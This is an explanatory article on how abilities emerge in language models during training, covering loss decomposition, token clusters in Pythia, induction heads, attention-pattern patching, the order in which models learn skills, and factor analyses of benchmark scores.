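QDG puts each token in a single cluster, although the theory implies that most tokens depend on several quanta. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate the skills that contribute to one prediction. Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on individual tokens through training and divides each change in loss among different directions of movement in the weights.

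A walk to the northeast is a walk north combined with a walk east. In the same way, a training step that changes millions of weights at once is a combination of movements along many separate directions. For a token x and a direction b, the share of the loss change that belongs to b is approximately:

change in loss on x along b ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

POLCA adds a correction for curvature, then sums these changes over training to get a curve for each token in each direction. It then clusters tokens whose curves have similar shapes. A token can belong to different clusters in different directions. The team chose the directions in which the average loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, and dropped any along which it rose over training as a whole.

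The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The digits of each answer that required a carry were known, so the clusters could be checked to see whether any had captured carrying. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well, but carries made up at most 51% of any cluster. They made up 97% of the best POLCA cluster.

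That comparison overstates POLCA's advantage, because the 97% is the best result from up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss curves give only one set of clusters. With random directions, the best cluster was still 90% carries. Much of the improvement therefore came from splitting the loss along any directions, even random ones.

The choice of directions made a larger difference to "hidden breakthroughs", which come after the average loss has leveled off. About 36% of the POLCA clusters had one, compared with 3% for random directions and none for the ordinary loss curves. But the formula dates a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a very gradual curve has such a moment. The 36% is therefore good evidence that the model was still learning some things late in training, but not that it learned them suddenly. The evidence for sudden learning comes from the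 plotted curves, some of which bend sharply.

The team also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had two clusters, and when the loss on one fell, the loss on the other rose. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital," and the other contained similar-looking phrases such as items in a list.

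A sharp fall in loss along one direction can also coincide with a rise along another, leaving the model's actual loss on a single token almost unchanged. Someone using the model would then notice no difference. A hidden breakthrough may therefore be a real event in training without being a new ability in Wei and colleagues' sense.

### The 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest collection of clusters. Chemists learn about a molecule by shining light on it and recording which frequencies it absorbs. Similarly, the team estimated how each component of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model would respond if a particular token, in its context, became slightly more common in the training text.

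To estimate this, they let the weights wander randomly near their trained values, with a pull toward settings where the overall loss stays low. They then calculated a number, called a susceptibility, for each token and component:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the rise in overall loss when only that component's weights change, ℓ is the loss on the token, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The model has 32 components in this analysis, so each token gets a profile of 32 numbers.

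The team calculated profiles for 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile, including code, court opinions, emails and medical papers. They linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar profiles, then searched for groups with many internal links and few links to other tokens. They found 510 groups, which together contain about 64% of the tokens. Unlike QDG, this method does not require choosing the number of groups in advance, although the number does depend on the search settings.

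Many of the clusters reflect a token's role in the text. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters, as are opening parentheses after a function name and those before a multiple-choice option. Different words can also share a cluster, such as "will," "must," "should" and "would" after a subject. Web pages have separate clusters for the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, and the bracket that closes it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the cluster descriptions and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their examples.

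The team also compared the clusters with the results of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Other researchers had trained the autoencoder on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. About half the clusters (259 of 510) had a matching feature, one that was unusually active on at least 80% of the tokens sampled from the cluster. This is good evidence that many of the patterns are real, because the two methods are so different and were applied to different models.

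The number 510 is much less meaningful. When the team repeated the analysis on larger Pythia models, they found fewer clusters:

| Parameters | Clusters found |
|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 |
| 31 million | 358 |
| 70 million | 254 |
| 160 million | 311 |
| 410 million | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 |

Under the theory of quanta, larger models should have more skills. Gordon and colleagues suspect that the decline in the number of clusters is mostly a measurement problem, since profiles are harder to estimate in models with more weights, and distances between longer profiles are noisier. Tokens that formed a cluster in the smallest model still tended to have similar profiles in the larger ones, which supports this explanation. The count also changed with the method, so clusters cannot yet be used to count a model's skills. When the team moved the weights by random noise, ignoring the loss, they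 found only 288 clusters in the same 14-million-parameter model, and the opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters.

Most of the clusters concern punctuation, formatting, grammar and code layout. Those from mathematical text concern notation and the wording of questions, such as the word "Let" at the start of a problem. Few of the clusters resemble the abilities usually listed as emergent, which a model this small doesn't have.

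### Whether a cluster has its own machinery

Clusters like these show that a model treats some kinds of text differently from others, but not that it uses a separate mechanism for each. Pythia-14M has 510 clusters and only 32 components, so most clusters must share components, or depend on combinations or small parts of them. Two tokens could also have similar profiles because the same patterns in the training text make both of them likely, which is how Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters.

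A better test is to remove a component and see which predictions get worse. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) did this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. They also tracked each head's complexity (roughly, the amount of information needed to specify its weights) during training. The heads' complexity curves were similar at first, then diverged in ways that matched the function each head ended up with. Some heads attended to the previous token, some matched brackets, some memorized common phrases, and two copied repeated text.

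The two copying heads had nearly the same complexity on ordinary training text, but one was clearly more complex on computer code. Removing that head did the most damage on repeated patterns full of punctuation and special characters, while the other head mattered more for ordinary language. This directly links a kind of text to a particular component, although both heads still do the same basic job. The researchers could not guarantee that their complexity estimates were accurate, but they had reason to trust their ranking of the heads.

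Removing a component can make it look unimportant even when the model normally relies on it, because later layers partly make up for a removed layer. Researchers call this the Hydra effect.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the best-known mechanism to appear along with an ability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it in 34 transformers. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a passage, it makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs." It depends on an attention head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to find what followed "Mrs" last time and copies it.

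In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The models also became much better at using context during this period. The team measured this by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th, which should be lower because the model has more preceding text to use. The gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which learning arithmetic would not do.

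A single mechanism can affect the predictions of many tokens and make some worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, one model got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter," because every earlier "Mrs" in the passage had come before "Dursley."

Olsson and colleagues tested whether the heads caused the improvement. A model with one layer can't normally form an induction head, so they altered the architecture to make one layer enough. One-layer models then showed the same improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models, removing the induction heads took away much of their ability to use context. For large models, they had only correlations, sometimes from as few as 15 points in training. They accepted that something else, such as learning to combine information across layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

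The cause is clearer in a much simpler transformer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model whose training can be followed with 19 numbers. Three of them make up the induction head, and the loss fell as those three grew. When the researchers let only those three change during training, the head formed in much the same way, but slightly faster.

Mechanisms can also appear together because they depend on the same feature of the training text. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical models on two artificial languages. One had a nested grammar, with documents made of sections and sections made of sentences. In the other, each token depended only on the few tokens before it.

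Models trained on the nested language developed induction heads at around 6,000 steps. At about the same time, they developed function vectors, which summarize internally the task shown by the examples in a prompt. They also showed the Hydra effect. Models trained on the other language developed none of the three. Induction heads and function vectors are different mechanisms, but they seem to have needed the same feature of the data, and they appeared together. Finding two mechanisms in a model is therefore not enough to show that the abilities they support emerge separately.

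### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

The most direct evidence about what changes when an ability appears comes from Baherwani and colleagues. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, and tested four simple abilities:

- copying a string of numbers that the prompt has already given in full
- completing a word that appeared earlier, such as supplying "tion" after a second "atten"
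- continuing a numbered list, the skill that QDG had found in a cluster
- working out who receives something, as when John and Mary are together and John hands over a drink

An ability counted as present from the first checkpoint where the model gave the correct next token a higher probability than any other. Larger models gained the abilities earlier on average, but models of the same size trained from different random seeds often differed widely. Even small models learned to complete the repeated word fairly early, while at around 124 million parameters most models never learned to identify the recipient.

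In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the correct number in the copying task stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between two consecutive checkpoints. This measure has no pass mark, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have created the jump. The model may still have improved before then, because a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on a graph of probability even though it halves the loss. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the jump happened within 0.7% of the training run.

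To find out what had changed, the team compared the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. An attention head does two jobs: it decides which earlier tokens to draw on, and it passes on information from them. The experiment replaced only the first:

1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record each head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but force one head to use its later pattern. Leave all the weights as they were.
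3. Record how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat for every head.
4. Take the 16 heads with the largest effects and replace all their patterns at once.

The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the missing ability. In the copying task, two of the heads had stopped attending almost evenly to every token. One now attended to the previous token and the other to the token that needed copying, the same division of labor as in an induction head. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), the researchers' plain-language account, reports that replacing just these two patterns was enough to produce most of the gain.

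This is strong evidence that the earlier model already had nearly everything it needed for these tasks except the right attention patterns. It is weaker evidence about which parts of the model had changed, because a head's attention pattern depends on what earlier layers pass to it and can improve through learning in those layers. The team also picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test, so the recovery is probably somewhat better than it would be on a new prompt.

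Even a single ability is less unified than the theory of quanta suggests. Different prompts for the copying task began to work at different points in training, so the main experiments used one prompt at a time. In seven of the 410-million-parameter models, the team compared the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts. On average, about 6 of the 16 were the same, nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, but in one model only 2 were.

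Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy suddenly, but learn more gradually when to do it, from one kind of prompt to another. Their comparison covers only copying, so it doesn't show whether copying and finding the recipient use different components. Showing that would require comparing the important attention heads across the two tasks and finding less overlap than between two prompts for the same task.

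### Why useful attention patterns are hard to find

Ordinary text has no known correct attention pattern, so the team built two artificial tasks that do. In the first task, the model reads a row of random bits and then predicts a second row. Each bit in the second row is the answer to its own light-switch puzzle, which depends on only a fixed set of bits in the first row. The hard part of each puzzle is getting a head to attend to those bits.

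A one-layer transformer learned the task in jumps when each row had 16 bits and each output bit depended on 3 of them. The loss stayed level, dropped when the model learned one output bit, then leveled off again. At one of these drops, two attention heads switched from attending evenly to the whole row to attending to the relevant bits. Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders. Every output bit appeared equally often and depended on the same number of inputs, so frequency can't explain the order, which seems to be due to chance.

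The team then added a bonus to the heads' attention scores for the relevant bits. The level stretches disappeared, and the model learned the task almost at once. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, a model without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with it finished in under 1,000.

One explanation is that training has to search for the right pattern, and there are more patterns to search when about half the bits are relevant:

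| Bits in the row | Relevant bits | Possible sets of relevant bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 |
| 16 | 3 | 560 |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 |
| 32 | 2 | 496 |
| 32 | 16 | about 601 million |

This fits the results fairly well. Models could learn any pattern in a row of 8 bits, and in a row of 16 they struggled most when about half the bits were relevant. But the number of sets can't be the whole explanation, and longer rows seem to be harder in themselves. With 32 bits, models almost always failed unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them, even though there are fewer ways to choose 2 bits from 32 than 3 from 16.

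The second task isolates the effect of length. The input consists of rows of colored cells. One of 256 hidden rules determines each cell's color from three neighboring cells in the row above, and the model has to infer the rule from the earlier rows. The correct attention pattern is simply the three cells above, however long the rows are.

Yet with longer rows, the loss took many more steps to begin falling, and with 512 cells per row no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. This is probably because an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly. In a row of 512 cells, each relevant cell gets only about 1/512 of the attention given to that row. Attending to it slightly more barely changes the prediction, so training does little to strengthen that attention.

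Longer rows also meant fewer separate examples in each training step, which could itself have slowed learning. But when the team added a bonus for the correct cells, the delay shrank to about 100 steps at every length. The number of examples was the same with and without the bonus, so finding the pattern must have been the main obstacle. Changing the number of rules or colors mostly had little effect on the delay, unless it made the task too hard to learn.

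These results suggest why larger models gain abilities earlier and more reliably. Adding attention heads lowered the final loss on both artificial tasks. If each head has some chance of learning a useful pattern, a model with more heads is more likely to learn one, much as a wider network in Edelman and colleagues' experiments was more likely to contain a lucky neuron. A model with 128 heads of the smallest possible size still learned the bit task, but heads that small slowed learning on the colored cells, probably because they had too little room to store information about the rule.

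Task difficulty also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns fixed connections between positions instead of using attention, learned the bit task about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on the colored cells.

These tasks are much simpler than three-digit addition or a law exam. The largest model had 410 million parameters, and each ability consisted of predicting a single next token. In the artificial tasks, the relevant tokens are always in the same positions, while an induction head has to find them by their content. The team warns that models may learn these two kinds of pattern differently. An ability that needs dozens of attention patterns might also appear more gradually than one that needs two.

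In one of their smaller experiments, the team trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial data before starting on ordinary text. Across four seeds, these models learned to complete repeated words earlier than models that had started with ordinary text, but they were not consistently earlier at continuing numbered lists. This difference would be expected if the two skills were separate, but four seeds are very few given how much chance alone can shift when an ability appears.

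## How far abilities emerge independently of one another

Addition and French translation could be independent in three ways. They could rely on different mechanisms, so that removing the attention heads needed for one would leave the other intact. They could appear at different times. Or their scores could be unrelated, so that knowing how well a model translates wouldn't help predict how well it adds.

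Abilities can be independent in mechanism, timing or scores without being independent in the other two. Two abilities with separate mechanisms can appear together if both depend on the same feature of the training text, as induction heads and function vectors did in the experiment by Rohweder and colleagues. Abilities that share a mechanism can appear at very different points in training if one also needs something the model learns later. The scores of two unrelated abilities will rise together across a set of models if the larger models are better at both. Experiments on attention heads, along with clusters of similar predictions, give some evidence of separate mechanisms, but mostly for simple skills, while researchers have studied timing and scores on a much wider range of tasks.

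### The order in which models learn

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* provides the best evidence on when abilities emerge. It proposes the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that different models learn skills in much the same order, and learn skills built from other skills after their parts.

The team wrote 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital, or working out who "she" refers to. The other 38 combined simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING," or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. Only exact answers counted as correct.

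The ten models ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Four were Pythia models, and four came from the OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 families. The other two, Amber and Crystal, were trained on very different text, since Crystal's was oriented toward code. The team tested about 20 checkpoints per model within the first trillion training tokens, and treated a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy was above 80%.

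The rank correlation between two models is 1 if both learned the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the 45 pairs of models, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, averaging 0.81. The lowest figure was for the 410-million-parameter Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which differ about thirtyfold in size and were trained on different text. The models learned copying first, followed by simple changes to strings, finding facts in a passage and resolving pronouns, and then logic and simple world knowledge. They learned arithmetic with several steps late.

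These correlations somewhat overstate the agreement. All the tasks a model never learned are tied for last place, and most tasks that involved reversing a word stayed near zero throughout training. If two models fail the same dozen tasks, their correlation rises, even though neither learned those tasks in any order.

The agreement also depends on what counts as learning a skill. When the team used a relative threshold, dating each skill to the point where a model reached a set fraction of its own best score on that task, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. The correlation between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the largest OLMo-2 fell from 0.66 to 0.08.

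The team's explanation is plausible. A weak model that peaks at 10% on a task reaches half its best score at 5%, which may be little more than noise, while a strong model that peaks at 90% has to reach 45%. But this means the shared order describes when models become good at a task, and doesn't show that they begin to improve in the same order.

A stable order also doesn't show whether the skills are separate. If models had a single general ability that improved steadily, and the tasks differed only in how much of it they required, every model would pass the tasks in order of difficulty. Separate skills would also produce a stable order if some were more common in ordinary text than others, as in the theory of quanta. Both explanations fit an average correlation of 0.81.

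### How the order can be stable when the dates are not

Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size often learned a skill at very different points in training, depending on the random seed. This can still be consistent with models learning skills in a shared order. The implicit curriculum study did not compare seeds, so a simple calculation must replace that comparison.

Suppose the typical dates at which models learn various skills range evenly from 5 billion to 1 trillion training tokens on a logarithmic scale. That is about 7.6 doublings. Suppose the seed also shifts each date at random, with a standard deviation of one doubling, so that a skill due at 100 billion tokens often arrives as early as 50 billion or as late as 200 billion. The variance between skills is then 7.6²/12, or about 4.9, and the variance due to the seed is 1. The correlation between the dates in two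 runs is:

variance between skills / (variance between skills + variance due to the seed) = 4.9 / 5.9 ≈ 0.83

Changing the random seed could therefore easily halve or double the time needed to learn a skill and still leave a correlation as high as the one the team observed. The correlation is high mainly because most pairs of skills are learned at very different times. If the random shifts follow a normal distribution, two skills typically learned at 20 billion and 320 billion tokens would switch order in about one run in 400, while two typically learned at 100 billion and 120 billion would switch in about 43% of runs.

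This also fits the artificial task, where the output bits were equally common and equally difficult, and the order in which the model learned them seemed to depend only on chance. A developer could reasonably expect a new model to copy text before it translates, but would have no good reason to expect it to learn French before Spanish.

### Skills built from other skills

The team also checked whether combined tasks emerged after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than any of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. With only about 20 checkpoints per model, a combined task and its parts will often seem to emerge at the same time, and these ties count as successes.

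The three clearest exceptions all involved giving the first letter of something. One possible reason is that the combined version is sometimes easier. A model asked for the first letter of a French translation can often guess it from the English word without producing the whole translation, because many French and English words begin with the same letter. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* also cites Khandelwal and Pavlick, who found that models sometimes solve a combined task step by step and sometimes more directly. A model with a direct method doesn't need to learn the parts first.

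Simple multiplication could explain many of the other 54 cases. The p^L formula applies to skills as well as tokens. If errors on the parts are independent, the chance of success on the combined task is the product of the chances on its parts. A model that is 80% accurate on each of two parts will be only 64% accurate on the combination. To reach 80% on the combination, it needs about 89% on each part, or about 93% if there are three parts. Combined tasks will therefore tend to pass a fixed threshold later than their parts, even if the model learns nothing new about combining them.

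Multiplication also means that combined abilities can't all be independent. A model that gets better at French should also get better at writing French in capitals and at giving the last letter of a French word. Fifty simple skills can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A model that improved modestly on all fifty could pass the threshold on hundreds of combinations at about the same size, and a researcher might count each one as a separate emergent ability.

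*What do Language Models Learn and When?* summarizes a theory by Arora and Goyal (2023) in which a fall in loss implies that a model gets better at both individual skills and groups of skills, with competence at both emerging at the same rate. The results on the order in which abilities emerge can't rule this out, because many of the ties in that order could be real.

To show that one skill depends on another, researchers would have to change the training. Chen and colleagues, in a 2023 study that the same paper describes, say that skill B depends on skill A if training on examples of A reduces the amount of data needed to learn B. This is a much better test than comparing when the two skills appear, because a hard skill usually appears after an easy one whether or not it depends on the easy one.

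Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators to draw large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to control size and color separately. Models learned color sooner when the contrast between red and blue was greater, and size sooner when the difference between large and small was greater. The researchers could therefore control which the models learned first by changing the training images.

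At first, the models tended to get only the more noticeable property right. When size differed more clearly than color, for example, they were more likely to draw a small circle in the wrong color. Later they learned, fairly suddenly, to combine the two. Park and colleagues could also get a model to draw the right image by altering its internal activity at a point in training when an ordinary request still failed. A model can therefore gain an ability before it passes a test for it. These were image models with two or three properties to learn, so the results are only suggestive for language models.

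### Predicting the learning curve of a combined task

If combined tasks reuse existing skills, their learning curves should resemble those of related tasks. The implicit curriculum team tested this on 26 combined tasks:

1. For each task, they averaged a model's internal activity over prompts that it answered correctly.
2. They left out one combined task.
3. They predicted its accuracy at each point in training from the accuracy of the other tasks, relying most on those with similar internal activity.
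4. They repeated this for every combined task and compared the predictions with the real curves.

The average R² for each model was between 0.68 and 0.84, where 1 means the predicted and real curves rise and fall together perfectly. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the prediction was almost perfect for translating French into English capitals (R² of 0.99) but much weaker for translating English into French capitals (0.51).

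Some of this success is easy to achieve, because most of the curves rise during training and almost any rising prediction will have a fairly high R². The method also needs correct answers to the left-out task before it can measure the internal activity. It can reconstruct how a model learned something it can already do, but it can't forecast an ability that no available model has.

The predictions got worse when the team used only simple tasks. The average error rose by 13.5 percentage points, although the average R² fell only from about 0.75 to 0.69. The predicted curves still had roughly the right shape but the wrong height. The team thinks combined tasks have something in common that their parts lack, such as an ability to chain operations. Multiplying the success rates of the parts could account for at least some of the difference, since two operations in a row leave more room for error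 than one.

### In-context learning as a common cause

Many emergent abilities might be one ability. The main candidate is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues note that people often use "emergent abilities" to mean in-context learning. Since most of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected use few-shot prompts, a small model that fails at both arithmetic and translation might lack only in-context learning, and both scores would jump once the model gained it.

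The strongest version of this idea, that the tasks require only in-context learning, doesn't fit the evidence because the abilities don't appear together. GPT-3 passed the three-digit arithmetic test at a much smaller size than MMLU, though both tests used examples. The models in the implicit curriculum study also learned their tasks from examples, but they could copy text long before they could do arithmetic with several steps. In the transformers that Olsson and colleagues studied, most of the improvement in using context came within the first 5 billion training tokens.

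More plausibly, many abilities require in-context learning along with something else. A model that can learn from examples but knows no French still can't translate "hello" into French. Its score will rise only when it has both, and whichever comes last will appear to cause the jump. In-context learning might also keep improving as models grow, and some tasks might require stronger in-context learning than others. Abilities would then be less independent than a list of thresholds suggests, though not identical.

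Testing the same model with and without examples would help, but the result could be hard to interpret. If a model can unscramble words only when the prompt contains examples, it may have learned the task from them, or they may only have clarified what it was supposed to do.

### Why scores rise together

In most collections of models, a model that scores well on one test usually scores well on others. This can happen even if the abilities are unrelated.

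Suppose a researcher tests ten models, arranged from smallest to largest. The fourth and all larger models have skill A, and the sixth and all larger models have skill B. Three models therefore have neither skill, two have only A, and five have both. The correlation between the skills is:

(5 × 3 − 2 × 0) / √(7 × 3 × 5 × 5) ≈ 0.65

The two skills are highly correlated because larger models are better at both, though neither helps a model learn the other. To find out whether the skills are related in any other way, a researcher would have to compare models of the same size.

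Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of size from real scores. His data covered 4,395 public models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of BIG-bench tasks on which early models did worse than the average person. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then fitted a curve predicting each task's score from parameter count, measured how far each model scored above or below the curve, and correlated these differences between tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

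Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it. The remaining 0.48 could reflect a shared ability or other differences between models, such as the amount and quality of their training text, which would raise or lower many scores at once. Parameter count explained only 12% to 52% of the variation in scores on individual tasks.

For recent commercial models, researchers often have to use release date instead of parameter count, because developers don't publish the counts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. A single weighted average of the five scores captured 90% of the variation between models. Removing the trend over time lowered the figure to 77%.

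Krakauer also looked for specialization by removing this weighted average from the scores. Most of the correlations between what remained were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that a general ability had been hiding more specialized ones. But the calculation produces negative correlations almost regardless of what the models are like. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a high value on one test must be offset by lower values on others. With five tests, the average correlation should be about −1/4.

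Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming. This pattern may reflect real differences between models, but 19 models are too few to be confident.

### How many abilities the scores contain

Factor analysis is the usual method for working out how many separate abilities lie behind a set of scores. Psychologists developed it to study human intelligence. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus a remainder specific to the test. For model i and test j with two factors:

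score(i, j) = w₁(j) × f₁(i) + w₂(j) × f₂(i) + remainder(i, j)

Each f measures how much of a factor the model has, and each w measures how much the test depends on that factor. If one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores, a model's score on any test is a good predictor of its scores on the rest.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this method to 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting text). Together these explained 82% of the variation between models.

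The three factors were moderately correlated with one another, but much of this could be due to size. The standard formula for removing a third quantity from a correlation is:

r(A, B without N) = (r_AB − r_AN × r_BN) / √((1 − r_AN²) × (1 − r_BN²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between two factors, and r_AN and r_BN are their correlations with the logarithm of parameter count. Applying the formula to the published figures gives:

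| Pair of factors | Published correlation | After removing parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modeling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning and language modeling | 0.22 | −0.04 |

With only 29 models, all these figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the three broad abilities were close to independent among models of similar size. Instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow instructions, gives another sign of this. Models with this training tended to score better on reasoning and worse on language modeling, which a single general ability couldn't explain.

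The factors themselves are less certain. By the usual standards of factor analysis, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, although a second statistical method also found three similar factors. Two of OpenAI's InstructGPT models had reasoning scores above 3, while no other model scored much above 1. The reasoning factor may therefore largely describe whatever made those two models different.

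Later studies have found between one and eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variation across 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also found one factor, using a standard rule that keeps a factor only if it is stronger than random data would produce. The same rule gave five factors in the data Kearns used. Maimon and colleagues, whose results Zhu summarizes, used a more permissive rule and found eight.

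| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

These numbers depend heavily on the choice of tests and the rule for counting. Burnell and colleagues, for example, could find a language-modeling factor only because they included tests of plain text prediction and grammar. None of the numbers is a count of what language models can do.

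The number of factors found can even depend on how scores are assumed to rise. Kearns first found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation shared between tasks. When he added parameter count to the analysis and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, he instead found two factors of similar strength, explaining 41% and 36%. He argues that the dominant factor had mostly been a stand-in for size. But the S-shaped curve without parameter count gave almost the same result (41% and 37%), so the dominant factor seems to have come largely from assuming that scores rise in a straight line.

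Zhu found that a second factor can improve predictions even when it is too weak to pass the counting rule. He predicted scores on four tests of paid professional work and similar tasks from the other tests in his set. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees.

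### Why a general factor doesn't imply a general ability

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general intelligence lay behind all the scores. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested instead that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that any two tests would share some of them. Krakauer discusses this explanation.

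Thomson's explanation fits well with the theory of quanta. Suppose there are 100 separate skills, and each model has a random selection of them. Two tests each draw on 60 skills and have 36 in common. Their scores will have a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6, even though the skills are independent. A strong general factor can therefore appear even when a model is made entirely of separate skills.

Developers' choices could also create a general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" explanation of this factor from a "contingent" one. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both explanations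 would produce much the same benchmark scores.

In data from dozens of tests, Epoch AI found one main dimension that captured about half the variation. A second dimension was much weaker and barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on this second dimension were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

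Comparing models from different years makes abilities look more closely linked than they are. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, but warned that models released many years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. GPT-2, released in 2019, is worse than a 2025 model at nearly everything, but that doesn't show that programming depends on general knowledge.

This problem could be avoided by comparing several abilities across many models that differ only in their seed, but public sets of such models are too small. With ten seeds, as in PolyPythias, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. With 200 runs, the number that Zhao and colleagues trained at each size, a correlation of about 0.14 would be enough, but they trained those models only to add.

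## What parameter count leaves out

Parameter count explained only part of the variation in scores among the public models Kearns studied. Much of the rest comes from choices developers make separately from size, including how much text to train on, what that text contains, and how much computation to allow for each answer.

### Training tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then fitted a formula to their losses:

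L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from seeing a limited amount of text. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives:

1.69 + 406.4/(280 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(300 × 10⁹)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

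The same calculation for Chinchilla gives a lower loss, although Chinchilla is a quarter of the size:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Extra loss from limited parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, published coefficients | 1.99 | 1.94 |
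| Predicted loss, corrected coefficients | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Gopher's extra parameters lower its loss by about 0.03, but Chinchilla's extra text lowers its loss by about 0.09.

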